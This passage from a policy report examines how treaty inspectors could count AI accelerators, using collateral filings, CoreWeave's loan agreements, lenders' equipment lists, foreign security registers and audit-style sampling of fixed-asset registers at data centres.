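CoreWeave's loans suit this kind of notice. CoreWeave announced that its July 2025 loan was secured by "substantially all assets" of CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII. The May 2026 agreement requires a claim on "substantially all now owned or at any time hereafter acquired tangible and intangible assets". For that loan, a notice with these three entries would satisfy Article 9:

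- debtor: CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC;
- secured party: U.S. Bank Trust Company, as collateral agent;
- collateral: all assets.

The same notice would cover one server or 10,000, and the lender would not have to change it as more servers arrived. It would name only the bank acting for the lenders, so a reader could not tell who had provided the money.

The place of filing does not show where the chips are. Under sections 9-301 and 9-307, the lender files in the state where the debtor is legally organised, which is Delaware for CoreWeave's special-purpose companies. The lender would therefore file in Delaware whether the data center was in Texas or New Jersey. A foreign company whose head office is in a country without a comparable register counts as located in the District of Columbia, even if its chips are in Ohio.

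An examiner can still use the notices to find companies. States index them by the debtor's name, so a search for CoreWeave, Inc. might miss the claims against its special-purpose companies. But Section 9-523 requires filing offices to sell bulk copies of their records, and an examiner with a full copy could search for notices that name the same collateral agent or mention GPUs.

Company names can also provide leads. The borrowers above include Compute Acquisition Co. II, IV and VII, so the examiner could ask CoreWeave whether it has companies numbered I, III, V and VI and what they own. Some may never have existed or may hold no chips.

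### The contract as a public exhibit

US securities rules require listed companies to file their important contracts. Law Insider's *0001193125-25-044231 Sample Contracts* (2025) lists exhibits from CoreWeave's stock-market listing, including the credit agreements for its 2023 and 2024 loans. A private company with no publicly traded securities has no such duty, so an examiner without a legal right to its contracts may never see them.

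Even a filed contract has large gaps. In the May 2026 agreement, CoreWeave blacked out the names of both customers, all four data-center sites and the suppliers that might provide GPU serial numbers. It said disclosure would probably harm its ability to compete. The agreement's table of contents lists a schedule of purchase orders and a "GPU Depreciation Amount Spreadsheet", but the public version omits both.

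Those titles alone are useful because an examiner could ask for both documents by name. The purchase orders should identify the equipment CoreWeave planned to buy. The spreadsheet supports a calculation of depreciation over six years, the same period CoreWeave uses in its accounts, so it probably contains the equipment's cost and the dates it entered service.

CoreWeave redacts different details in different filings. A definition in another contract it filed names OpenAI as the customer, dates the underlying agreement to 7 March 2025 and refers to "Dell GPU Servers". Latham & Watkins (2025) announced that the July 2025 loan would pay for equipment to serve OpenAI. An examiner can therefore recover some of the missing names, though not the number of chips, by comparing contracts, law firms' announcements and press reports.

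The May agreement also shows why a national declaration cannot rely on the borrower's address alone. The companies that could be liable for the debt include the Delaware borrower and a subsidiary in British Columbia, and the lenders required notices in both the United States and Canada. Some of the servers may therefore be in Canada. If half of an estimated 100,000 accelerators were there, counting them all as American would overstate the United States total by 50,000.

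### The lender's own files

The lender's files come closest to the asset register that a treaty inspector would want. Under the May 2026 agreement, the borrower has to supply:

| Document or right | Timing |
|---|---|
| Purchase orders for new equipment | Before every draw except the first |
| Serial numbers of the server racks bought with the money | Within 60 days of each draw |
| Construction and installation report | Within 15 business days of the end of each month |
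| Operating report | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter |
| Access to financial records and property | On reasonable notice, with one visit a year at the borrower's expense |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have governments update their chip registers at least every 90 days. These lenders get serial numbers for new equipment sooner than that, and they get installation reports three times as often.

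The serial numbers are for racks, however, and a rack can contain many accelerators, such as the 72 in each of Nvidia's GB200 racks. If the loan paid for 87,000 to 109,000 accelerators in racks of that size, the lenders' list would have only about 1,200 to 1,500 entries. CoreWeave must make a reasonable effort to pass on each GPU's serial number only if certain suppliers send it a document listing those numbers.

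The lender's list would still be correct if someone removed several accelerators from a rack. The agreement lets the lenders' representatives "visit and visually inspect" the borrower's property, but it does not require them to open the racks and count the accelerators. A treaty inspector would need to check the hardware physically, as in an on-site audit of an asset register.

Lenders also tolerate larger losses than an inspector could. The borrower has to give formal notice of damage or theft that costs more than $80 million, which is the price of 1,600 to 2,000 accelerators at $40,000 to $50,000 each. The draft treaty would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A separate clause in the loan requires notice if a "material" part of the collateral is damaged or destroyed, but 100 missing accelerators would probably not be material to a $3.1 billion loan.

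The borrower prepares most of these documents itself, so they are not fully independent of its other records. They are still useful because a borrower, like a company selling shares, has more reason to exaggerate its equipment than to hide it. If a rack appears in a lender's file in June but not in a declaration in December, the government should be able to explain where it went.

The files are confidential, so an examiner would need the cooperation of the country where the lenders are based. A few requests might be enough to get them. U.S. Bank Trust Company was the collateral agent for CoreWeave's loans of 2023, May 2024 and May 2026. It may not hold every equipment list, but it should know which lenders to ask.

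### Working the $2.3 billion loan back to chips

Without access to those files, an examiner can still try to estimate the number of accelerators from the size of the loan:

accelerators = amount borrowed ÷ share of cost that lenders financed ÷ installed cost per accelerator

For CoreWeave's 2023 loan, suppose lenders financed 60 to 90 per cent of the cost and each accelerator cost $30,000 to $50,000.

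| Share financed | Implied equipment | At $50,000 each | At $40,000 each | At $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.6 billion | 51,000 | 64,000 | 85,000 |
| 75% | $3.1 billion | 61,000 | 77,000 | 102,000 |
| 60% | $3.8 billion | 77,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 |

CoreWeave was running about 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023, including roughly 36,000 it had added that year. Even the lowest estimate in the table is 15,000 higher than the year-end total.

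CoreWeave's accounts explain much of the difference. At the end of 2023, the company's technology equipment in service and construction in progress totaled about $3.6 billion, within the implied range of $2.6 billion to $3.8 billion. Construction in progress made up more than half of that total.

Many of the chips had therefore probably been delivered but not switched on, or were still on order. The two records are consistent if the examiner compares the loan with these chips as well as the running GPUs.

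CoreWeave may also not have borrowed all the money by then. A debt note in its accounts describes the loan as "up to" $2.3 billion, and the delayed-draw structure allowed it to borrow in stages. If it had drawn only $1.5 billion by December, the lowest estimate would fall from 51,000 accelerators to 33,000. Some of the money may also have gone to hiring, which the company's 2023 announcement mentioned alongside buying computing equipment.

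An examiner has to estimate chips from the total amount drawn, not the balance on a later date. CoreWeave is repaying the 2023 loan in quarterly instalments until March 2028, but it keeps the chips. Lockwood's table lists the loan at $2.01 billion. If CoreWeave had drawn the full $2.3 billion and repaid the difference, an estimate based on $2.01 billion would be 13 per cent too low.

The calculation works better for the company as a whole. Lockwood lists $7.15 billion of debt secured on GPUs: $2.01 billion from the 2023 loan, $3.84 billion from the 2024 loan and $1.3 billion of financing from equipment makers. If lenders financed 71.42 per cent of the cost, as in the 2026 agreement, the equipment cost about $10 billion. That would buy 200,000 accelerators at $50,000 each, or 250,000 at $40,000. CoreWeave was running about 250,000 at the end of 2024, with perhaps as many as 80,000 more waiting.

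Some of this agreement is luck, because the financing ratio comes from a later loan and CoreWeave had already repaid part of the debt. But the result suggests that lenders had financed most of CoreWeave's chips, so an examiner who could read the lenders' equipment lists would see most of them.

Loan amounts are most reliable as a minimum estimate of what a borrower has spent. If a borrower has drawn $3.1 billion and the contract limits loans to 71.42 per cent of eligible spending, it should have spent at least $4.3 billion. A government that declared only $2 billion worth of chips for that borrower would need to explain the difference. Loan amounts cannot set a maximum, because a company may also own chips that it bought without a loan.

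### Other borrowers, leases and bonds

Other companies besides CoreWeave have borrowed against GPUs. In April 2024, Lambda announced a $500 million loan secured on its chips, and IREN and Nscale have credit agreements that restrict sales of their GPU servers. Companies that rent out GPUs have reason to take these loans because they need to buy the chips before they can earn anything from them.

xAI has used a lease instead. According to press reports in October 2025, investors planned to put about $20 billion into a special-purpose company that would buy Nvidia chips for the second Memphis data center and rent them to xAI for five years. Up to $12.5 billion of this would be debt secured on the chips, or about 63 per cent of the total. The special-purpose company would own the chips and xAI would possess them, so both would count as holders.

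A lease can lead to a public notice even when nobody has borrowed against the chips. Section 9-505 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets the owner of leased equipment file a financing statement in case a court later decides that the lease was really a sale on credit, and many equipment lessors do so. The notice names the company using the equipment as the debtor, which is often the name an inspector needs.

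Asset-backed bonds spread the same debt among more investors. A special-purpose company buys a collection of leases or customer contracts and sells bonds that it repays from their income. Through 2025, data-center companies mostly used such bonds to finance buildings, repaying them from tenants' rents. If the bonds become common for accelerators, the trustee and the rating agencies will receive regular reports on the assets. But these bonds are usually sold privately to large investors, so outsiders may see only a summary.

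Financing from equipment makers is easy to overlook. Lockwood's table includes $1.3 billion of it, which is secured on GPUs but separate from CoreWeave's large delayed-draw loans. Someone who searched only for big lenders' announcements would have missed this debt and the accelerators behind it. If the manufacturers financed the full cost at $50,000 each, that would be 26,000 or more accelerators.

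### Collateral registers in other countries

Most large economies have some public record of claims on movable property, but the contents vary a great deal.

| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to search | The state where the debtor is organised | The company's page at Companies House | One national database |
| What is public | A short notice | A form and a copy of the charge document | A notice with a description of the collateral |
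| When it expires | After five years unless renewed | It does not expire | On a date the lender chooses, up to 30 years away |
| Location of equipment | Not required | Not required | Not required |

In the United Kingdom, a lender has 21 days to register a charge, the British term for this kind of claim. If it misses the deadline, the claim is worthless against other creditors in a bankruptcy, so lenders rarely miss it. They must submit a copy of the document that created the charge, which anyone can read online for free. The parties can remove signatures and bank account numbers, but they cannot black out commercial terms as CoreWeave did. Any list of servers attached to the document also becomes public.

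Lenders can avoid disclosing the equipment in the filing by listing it in a separate document. The British register is also organised by company rather than by equipment. Since 2011, foreign companies have not had to register charges there, even over property in the United Kingdom. A Delaware company with 10,000 accelerators near London could borrow against all of them without leaving any record at Companies House.

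China's central bank has, through its credit reference center, run a single national system for registering claims on most movable property since January 2021. The system covers finance leases and loans secured on production equipment, so it should include many ways of paying for accelerators. Lenders enter the information themselves, and the center does not verify it. They can describe the collateral in general terms as long as it is reasonably identifiable, and users search by the debtor's name.

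For a treaty, this database has an advantage over the American system because nobody has to work out which state to search. It would still show only the Chinese chips that someone had borrowed against or leased. A foreign examiner would probably also need the Chinese government's cooperation to search it on a large scale.

Canadian law ties filings more closely to the equipment's location. For ordinary goods that stay in one place, a lender generally registers its claim in the province where the goods are, but it registers claims on contracts and bank accounts where the debtor is located. The British Columbia filings for CoreWeave's May 2026 loan could therefore relate to servers in the province or only to the subsidiary's other assets. An examiner would have to read the registration, and perhaps ask the lender, to find out which.

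### Missing, expired and duplicate claims

The biggest gap in all these registers is accelerators that nobody has pledged. The largest holders can pay for most of their equipment from profits and from bonds that give investors no claim on particular machines. CoreWeave had an estimated 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with at least 2.2 million for Meta. Even a perfect search of the notices could therefore cover CoreWeave well and still miss most of the accelerators in the United States.

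A notice can also lapse while the borrower still has the chips. Under section 9-515 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a financing statement normally lapses after five years unless the lender renews it in the last six months of that period. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan runs from March 2026 to March 2032, so a notice filed when it closed would lapse a year before the debt was due unless renewed. The lender has good reason to renew it, since other creditors could otherwise gain priority, but an examiner who finds an expired notice should not conclude that the borrower no longer has the chips.

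Repayment can also remove a lender's notice from the register while the chips are still in use. CoreWeave's 2023 loan ends in March 2028, when the oldest chips securing it will be less than five years old and probably still running. CoreWeave can then ask the lenders to withdraw their notice. The reverse also happens when a lender forgets to withdraw an old notice, which may leave a claim on the register for equipment that the company scrapped years ago.

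Counts based on loans are too high when the same accelerators secure more than one loan. Suppose a company has 10,000 accelerators that cost $450 million and borrows 70 per cent of that amount, or $315 million, against them from each of two lenders that don't know about each other. An examiner who adds the loans and divides by 70 per cent will estimate $900 million of equipment, or 20,000 accelerators. An honest declaration of 10,000 would then appear to omit half of the stock.

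When lenders accept assets as security, there is a real risk that the borrower has pledged the same assets to someone else. First Brands, an American maker of car parts, and Tricolor, a company that sold used cars and lent money to the buyers, both went bankrupt in September 2025. Both faced allegations that they had used the same assets, customers' unpaid invoices at First Brands and car loans at Tricolor, to raise money from more than one lender. Neither case involved accelerators, but they showed that experienced lenders could miss the problem for a long time.

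CoreWeave's May 2026 agreement has several defences against this. The special-purpose company must keep its assets and records separate from those of every other company and can take on only limited additional debt. Before the first payment, the lenders received the results of searches for existing claims against both the borrower and CoreWeave. Some of the servers came from CoreWeave, so a search under the borrower's name alone could miss a claim against the previous owner.

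Two "all assets" notices against the same company can be legitimate, because lenders often agree that one of them will be paid first and the other second, and both file notices. To find out whether two loans are secured on the same accelerators, the examiner has to compare their equipment lists. Each lender normally sees only its own list, so an examiner with access to both could find a duplicate that neither lender knew about. A dishonest borrower could still give the lenders different serial numbers for the same rack, and someone would have to inspect the data center to detect that.

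## Auditing the fixed-asset register on site

A company's fixed-asset register should list all the equipment it owns, whereas a lender's equipment list covers only the machines pledged to that lender. If an agreement gave inspectors the register, its supporting documents and the right to enter the company's data centers, they could count accelerators directly instead of estimating the number from financial figures. They could also check whether the listed accelerators exist and whether the register omits any.

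### What a register entry contains

Companies design their own registers, but an entry for a GPU server might look like this invented one.

| Field | Example | Use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Asset number | 0048213 | Should match a tag on the machine |
| Description | Server with 8 H100s | Gives the type and number of accelerators |
| Serial number | The manufacturer's number for the server | Links the entry to the supplier's records |
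| Cost | $360,000 | Links the entry to the invoice and the accounts |
| In-service date | 14 May 2024 | Shows when depreciation began |
| Site | Data center, hall and rack | Tells the inspector where to look |
| Status | In service, in storage, under repair or disposed of | Shows whether the machine should be there |

Finance staff keep the register mainly to calculate depreciation, and they may record no more detail than that requires. If 1,000 servers enter service on the same day with the same booked life, a single line produces the same depreciation as 1,000 lines. An entry for "GPU cluster, phase 2, $360 million" could cover 8,000 accelerators at $45,000 each without listing any serial numbers.

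The engineers who run the data center usually have a more detailed list than the fixed-asset register, because they need to find machines that fail. Avellar and Grunewald would have companies submit a rack map, shipping and receiving logs, and the inventory list before an inspection. With these, inspectors could ask the company to split each register entry that covers a whole project into individual machines before testing starts.

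Repairs can also leave outdated serial numbers in the register. A manufacturer may replace a faulty accelerator for free under warranty, and because the company has spent nothing, its finance staff may not update the books. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 500,000 would have about 2,250 replacements a year.

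If nobody updated the list, about 1.35 per cent of the serial numbers would be wrong after three years, even if no accelerators were missing. A random check of 299 accelerators would turn up about four mismatches, and an honest company would have about a 2 per cent chance of showing none. Inspectors therefore need the repair log too, and should count a mismatch against the company only if the log and the manufacturer's records of returned parts do not explain it.

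### The auditing standards

Financial auditors have long compared lists with physical objects. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Its *AS 1105* covers audit evidence in general, and its *AS 2510* covers inventories. Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) or national editions of them. The British regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has issued *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), on audit evidence, and *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 501* (2022), which covers inventories among other things.

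Inventory means goods a company holds for sale or will use up in production. Servers that a company runs itself are fixed assets, so the inventory standards do not require auditors to count them. An agreement would have to create that duty, though it could adopt the procedure those standards use for inventory.

It should also describe the tests in full, because the standards are changing. The FRC issued a new edition of ISA 501 in September 2025. The IAASB, which writes the international standards, is taking comments on a new ISA 500 until 15 December 2026 and may open a consultation on the inventory part of ISA 501 in February 2027, according to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). The PCAOB is considering changes to AS 2510, which contains some of its oldest requirements.

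### The tests in order

#### Matching the register to the accounts

The general ledger is a company's master record of its transactions, sorted by account. The costs of all the servers in the register should add up to the ledger's server account balance, and the ledger should match the audited accounts. For CoreWeave at the end of 2024, the register's entries for technology equipment should have totalled $9.15 billion. A shortfall of $90 million could mean that 2,000 accelerators, at $45,000 each, were missing from the register.

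Inspectors should first compare the register's total with the company's published accounts, which helps to establish that they have the real register. If the company has prepared a shortened copy for them, the totals will not match. Under AS 1105, financial auditors must similarly test the accuracy and completeness of information that a company produces for them, or the company's controls over it. Inspectors should also ask for a copy of the register as it stood on the declaration date, since a company may overwrite its electronic records.

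But totals can match even when entries have been altered, if the changes cancel out. A company with 500,000 accelerators could delete the entries for 10,000 of them, worth $450 million, and add $918 to the recorded cost of each of the others. The total would stay the same, and inspectors would notice only if they compared the entries with invoices and found the recorded costs about 2 per cent too high.

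#### From the register to the machines

Inspectors test whether recorded assets exist by picking register entries at random and looking for the machines. ISA 500 treats physical inspection as potentially reliable evidence that an asset exists, but not necessarily that the company owns it. Ownership matters less for a treaty, because a company that possesses an accelerator is a holder even if it doesn't own it.

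A matching label doesn't prove that a server on site is the one listed in the register. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged scheme, in which non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers took the place of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

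Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present against names submitted in advance, inspecting the stickers for tampering, and confirming that the equipment works. Switching on an accelerator and verifying its identity with its built-in cryptographic key would provide stronger proof but take more time.

Inspectors also need to control the movement of servers between sites. A company could show them a group of servers on Monday and truck the same machines to another data center for a visit on Thursday. Visiting both sites at once or sealing the racks after the first visit would prevent this.

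#### From the machines to the register

To test whether the register is complete, inspectors choose machines on the data-center floor, read their serial numbers and ask the company for the matching entries. ISA 501 describes tracing inventory items both from the records to the goods and from the goods to the records.

Inspectors should choose the racks themselves and include rooms that staff describe as empty or as belonging to someone else. Under ISA 500, a refusal to provide information can be audit evidence, and inspectors could treat a locked room the same way. General inconvenience is not a valid reason under ISA 501 for an auditor to miss an inventory count, and an agreement could apply a similar rule to companies that say a visit would disrupt their work.

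#### Purchase orders, deliveries and payments

Each sampled machine should have a purchase order, a delivery note, an invoice and a bank payment that match its entry in the register. Inspectors can also start from the invoices and payments and look for the machines.

ISA 500 uses a company's unpaid bills to show why the direction of testing matters. To find bills the company has left out of its records, an auditor would look at later payments, suppliers' statements, unpaid invoices and delivery records that match no invoice. Testing the recorded bills is irrelevant for this purpose. The same documents could lead an inspector to accelerators missing from the register.

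If a company paid $22.5 billion for 500,000 accelerators but entered only 490,000 in its register, the payments for the other 10,000 would total $450 million, or 2 per cent of the spending. Inspectors could select dollars at random from the payments and trace each one to a machine and its register entry. Larger payments would have a proportionately larger chance of selection. With 149 selections, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one dollar spent on the unregistered accelerators. The method works only if they have statements for every bank account the company used.

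AS 1105 generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable outsider as more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company. If the company passes on an electronic document it received from an outsider, the auditor has to check whether the company changed it, or test the company's controls over such documents. Banks should therefore send their statements directly to the inspectors, and suppliers should confirm directly with the inspectors which serial numbers they delivered.

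#### Cut-off, storage and disposals

A declaration applies to a particular date, but inspectors will usually arrive later. They have to work back from their count:

accelerators on the declaration date = accelerators counted − arrivals since + departures since

If a company declares 100,000 accelerators for 31 December and inspectors count 101,500 on 20 January, the declaration is correct if 2,000 arrived and 500 left between those dates. Delivery and shipping records have to support both the arrivals and the departures. ISA 501 has the same requirement for inventories counted on a date other than that of the accounts. But records cannot replace the count. AS 2510 states that if an auditor has doubts about inventory quantities, "tests of the accounting records alone will not be sufficient".

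Accelerators in transit can be missing from both the seller's and the buyer's records. The seller may remove them when they leave the factory, and the buyer may not enter them until they arrive. If a company receives 250,000 accelerators a year and each delivery takes two weeks, nearly 10,000 are in transit at any time. An agreement could avoid this gap by counting every chip as the seller's until the buyer signs for it, though chips that cross a border would also need a rule on which country declares them.

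Spares may be in a storeroom, under a separate account for parts, or in another company's warehouse. When an outside custodian holds the goods, AS 2510 ordinarily requires the auditor to get written confirmation directly from the custodian. If the amounts are significant, the auditor must also take further steps, such as observing a count or, if the goods are collateral, confirming the details with the lender. The examiner could also compare counts from any inspections by lenders.

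Inspectors should sample the entries that the company has closed as disposals since its last declaration and ask for evidence of sale, export or destruction. They should also check whether the serial numbers of any machines on the floor match those recorded as scrapped.

### What an ordinary audit lets through

Inspectors would still need to check for servers at listed companies that already have auditors, because a server could pass through several annual audits without anyone going to look for it. A financial audit is designed to find material errors, meaning those large enough to influence investors. According to *Audit Of Financial Statement Components*, a polytechnic textbook, an auditor who returns to the same company also concentrates on the current year's transactions and relies on documents to verify additions and disposals.

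Auditors often start by setting materiality at 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, although they use their own judgment. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $60 billion, that would be $3 billion, or about 67,000 accelerators at $45,000 each. Auditors usually apply a lower limit to individual accounts, but even a third of the $3 billion would buy about 22,000 accelerators.

If a company makes a loss, its auditor may use revenue instead of profit. One per cent of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue of $1.9 billion would be $19 million, or about 420 accelerators. That threshold is much stricter but still far above the 16 H100s at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start to regulate a cluster.

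Even a strict monetary limit can miss fully depreciated accelerators, because removing them from the register doesn't change net book value or profit. If a company wrongly removed 50,000 of them, investors might not care, but an inspector would lose track of those working chips.

Treaty inspectors can use auditors' methods with a different error tolerance. An earlier version of the PCAOB's sampling standard based the sample size on the error the auditor could tolerate, the acceptable risk of wrongly approving the balance, and the characteristics of the items. An agreement could set the tolerable error in H100-equivalents instead of dollars.

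### How many entries to check

PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as testing fewer than all the items in order to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. If a fraction *p* of the entries is false and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance that they find no fault is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent. If *p* is 1 per cent, that takes 299 checks, because 298 leave the chance just above 5 per cent. The table gives the number of checks needed for a register that lists 500,000 accelerators individually.

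| False entries to detect | Share of register | Checks needed, with no fault found |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 500 | 0.1% | About 2,995 |
| 16 | 0.0032% | About 85,000 |

The figure of 85,000 assumes that inspectors never check the same entry twice, which makes little difference to the smaller samples. Inspectors would have to check 17 per cent of the fleet to find a set of missing accelerators the size of the draft treaty's threshold. At 20 minutes per check, 299 checks would take about 100 hours of work, 2,995 about 1,000 hours and 85,000 more than 28,000 hours.

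If at least 1 per cent of the entries were false, inspectors who checked 299 of them would have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault. A clean sample of that size still does not prove that 99 per cent of the entries are true. If the inspectors find one unexplained fault, they can say with the same confidence only that less than about 1.6 per cent of entries are false. To bring that limit back down to 1 per cent, they would have to plan 473 checks and find no more than one fault. They should also investigate the fault, since even one dummy server would suggest deliberate deception.

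The result applies to the register as a whole. To get the same assurance about each data center, inspectors need nearly 300 checks at every site. For a company with 32 data centers, as CoreWeave had at the end of 2024, that is more than 9,000 checks in total.

Inspectors also have to spread their checks across many racks. Suppose a company keeps its accelerators in racks of 72 and 1 per cent of the racks are dummies. Checking every accelerator in four racks takes 288 checks but gives only a 4 per cent chance of finding a dummy. Checking one random accelerator in each of 299 random racks raises the chance to 95 per cent. The second method would have the same chance of detecting the removal of 1 per cent of the accelerators from otherwise genuine racks.

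Inspectors may also want to examine suspicious machines, but they have to keep those results separate. AS 1105 does not allow auditors to project results from items they chose for a particular reason to the rest. It does suggest testing every item when software can do the work effectively. If inspectors could verify each accelerator's identity over a network, they could check every one that was switched on and sample only those in storage.

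Regular inspections seem affordable. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if inspectors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per inspection. The estimate covers only chips that auditors already know about and have agreed to monitor.

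### Why sampling the register cannot find unlisted machines

The Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, requires auditors to choose samples so that every item in the population has a chance of selection. When inspectors sample from a register, the population is the list of entries, so an unlisted machine cannot be selected, however large the sample.

The PCAOB's sampling guidance gives the same warning about money that customers owe a company: "confirming recorded receivables cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded receivables". It classes this as a nonsampling risk, meaning the auditor has chosen the wrong test and would get the wrong answer even after checking every item.

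Sampling machines from the floor gives unlisted ones a chance of selection. If inspectors choose 299 accelerators at random from all the rooms they can enter and find a register entry for each, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the accelerators in those rooms are unlisted. The sample does not cover other buildings. If CoreWeave had kept one average-sized data center off its register at the end of 2024 and hidden the site from inspectors, about 3 per cent of its fleet would have been missing, and even checking every machine at the other 31 sites would not have revealed it.

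Company books can still help inspectors find a hidden building, because the building needs electricity, insurance and staff. Inspectors could compare the sites in the register with the addresses on power bills, leases and insurance policies. If a power bill showed an unlisted site using 11 MW, the average for CoreWeave's data centers, it would be hard for the company to claim that the site was an office.

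Employees are another source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates finding hidden data centers from checking declared ones, and suggests interviews and whistleblower programmes for both. Both methods are fairly simple and have precedents, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A few technicians could keep one room secret more easily than hundreds of employees could keep a large data center secret.

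### What a register can properly leave out

Inspectors will find some accelerators on the floor that are missing from the company's register for ordinary reasons, so a missing entry does not always mean the company is hiding the machine.

| Machines | Why they may have no entry | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | The leasing company owns them | The lease and the owner's register |
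| Customers' machines hosted on site | The company supplies only space, power and cooling | The hosting contract and the customer's register |
| Items charged to expense | They cost less than the company's limit for fixed assets, or staff bought them as repair parts | Maintenance and supplies accounts |
| Sister companies' machines | Each legal entity may keep its own register | The group's ownership chart and the other registers |

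Most accelerators cost too much for a company to treat as minor supplies, but Google pays roughly $6,000 to $6,500 for each TPU. A company that records only items above $10,000 as fixed assets could expense spare chips at that price, and a box of 100 would not appear in the register.

Inspectors can use group accounts to look for missing sister companies. Consolidated accounts combine a parent company with its subsidiaries, so the registers of all the entities should add up to the published total. If CoreWeave handed over only the parent's register, the servers owned by its special-purpose companies would leave a large gap. This check does not work for companies that share a private owner but have no common parent that publishes accounts.

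Suppose inspectors count 12,000 accelerators at a site but find only 9,200 in the operator's register. The operator explains that 1,600 belong to customers, 800 are leased, 240 belong to a sister company and 100 are spares charged to expense. That leaves 60 unexplained. The inspectors should check that the customers, the leasing company and the sister company list their accelerators at that address. Otherwise, an operator could attribute hidden machines to a customer who has no record of them. If the records agree, the examiner can also avoid counting these 2,640 accelerators twice.

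### Protecting confidential information

A competitor could learn from a complete register what the company paid for its equipment, how quickly it is expanding and perhaps which customers use which halls. CoreWeave has blacked out customer names and data-center sites even in contracts it had to publish. Companies are likely to object more strongly if the inspectors work for the government of a foreign country with its own AI industry.

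This objection is stronger for prices and customers than for chip counts, which CoreWeave and Tesla have sometimes chosen to publish. Inspectors on the floor need only each machine's type, serial number, location and status. However, someone has to see the costs to match the register to the accounts, and costs are among the most sensitive details in the register.

Grunewald proposes that the US government accredit independent private firms to inspect exported chips. Auditors could include the Big Four accounting firms and testing companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, which already handle clients' confidential information. The importer would hire the auditor. The Bureau of Industry and Security would approve the audit plan and could penalise a firm that failed to follow it.

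A similar role already exists at some sites. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) discloses that the firm is the US-approved third-party security consultant for the GPU section of Shaheen III, a supercomputer in Saudi Arabia. The paper argues for wider use of such overseers, which would probably bring the firm more work, and acknowledges this interest. It does not settle how to accredit overseers, control conflicts of interest, avoid dependence on a few firms or decide who is liable for mistakes.

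A treaty would also need auditors whom both governments trust. China has little reason to rely on an American firm hired by an American company, and the United States would object to a Chinese firm hired by a Chinese company. Each government could appoint one member of a joint team, which would see the full register but report only the totals and any unexplained differences. The governments would have to trust their own appointees to keep the rest secret.

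Sealed commitments would reduce how much of the register even the auditors see. On the declaration date, the company would use a mathematical function to turn each line of its register, together with a random number, into a short code. It would combine these codes into one and give the inspectors that code and the number of lines. Nobody could practically recover the register from the combined code, and the company could not change a line without changing the code.

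The inspectors would then select 299 line numbers. The company would reveal only those lines, and the inspectors would recompute the codes to confirm that the lines were in the sealed register. A register of 500,000 accelerators, with one line for each server of eight, would have 62,500 lines, and the inspectors would see less than 0.5 per cent of them. If the inspectors chose a machine on the floor, the company would have to reveal the matching line, and it could not add one after they had arrived. Some types of commitment can also be added together while sealed, so inspectors could check the total cost without seeing individual prices.

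*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also favours confidentiality-preserving methods for declarations. But sealing an incomplete register only stops the company from changing it later, so inspectors would still have to search the buildings for unlisted machines.

A company could undergo the existence test alone without admitting inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest selecting accelerators at random by serial number and giving the company 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office for examination. A treaty could specify a neutral location instead.

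Inspectors have to walk through the site to check that the register is complete. Companies could limit what inspectors learn by switching off screens and covering customer names, as long as serial numbers stay visible. They could not be allowed to close off whole rooms to protect a customer, because a company with unlisted accelerators would put them in those rooms.

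## State-owned, private and offshore holders

Inspectors can ask for an asset register only if they know who has the accelerators. Most of the holders described so far are listed on American stock exchanges and have to publish more than almost anyone else. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest of them own about 60 per cent of all Nvidia computing power. Roughly a quarter belongs to owners that Epoch AI doesn't track individually, and it knows of no full breakdown.

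### What each kind of holder has to publish

| Holder | Accounts open to the public | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Audited accounts every year, with shorter reports in between | Investor calls, some loan contracts |
| Listed company controlled by a state | The same | Tenders, statements about computing capacity |
| Private company in the United Kingdom or Singapore | Annual accounts in most cases, much shorter for small firms | Names of directors and shareholders |
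| Private company in the United States | Usually none | Lenders' notices, suppliers' and landlords' filings |
| University or public laboratory | At most, accounts for the whole institution | Published machine specifications, purchase notices |
| Military or intelligence service | Budget totals, with secret programmes left out or merged | Unclassified contracts, suppliers' records |

A stock-market listing affects disclosure more than state ownership does. A state-controlled telecom operator with shares in Hong Kong publishes audited accounts, while a private American start-up with as many accelerators may publish nothing.

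Government-backed projects often appear in company accounts too. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that build a country's own AI capacity, and they brought in 15 per cent of its data-center revenue in 2025. That is $30 billion out of about $200 billion, or 600,000 to 750,000 accelerators at the installed costs used for Meta. According to Epoch AI, governments generally champion these projects but companies own them. An examiner who looked for them in government property records would therefore miss most of the chips.

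### China

Outside researchers can say little about which Chinese organisations hold which chips. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers collectively. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data to chart large AI clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

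#### Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
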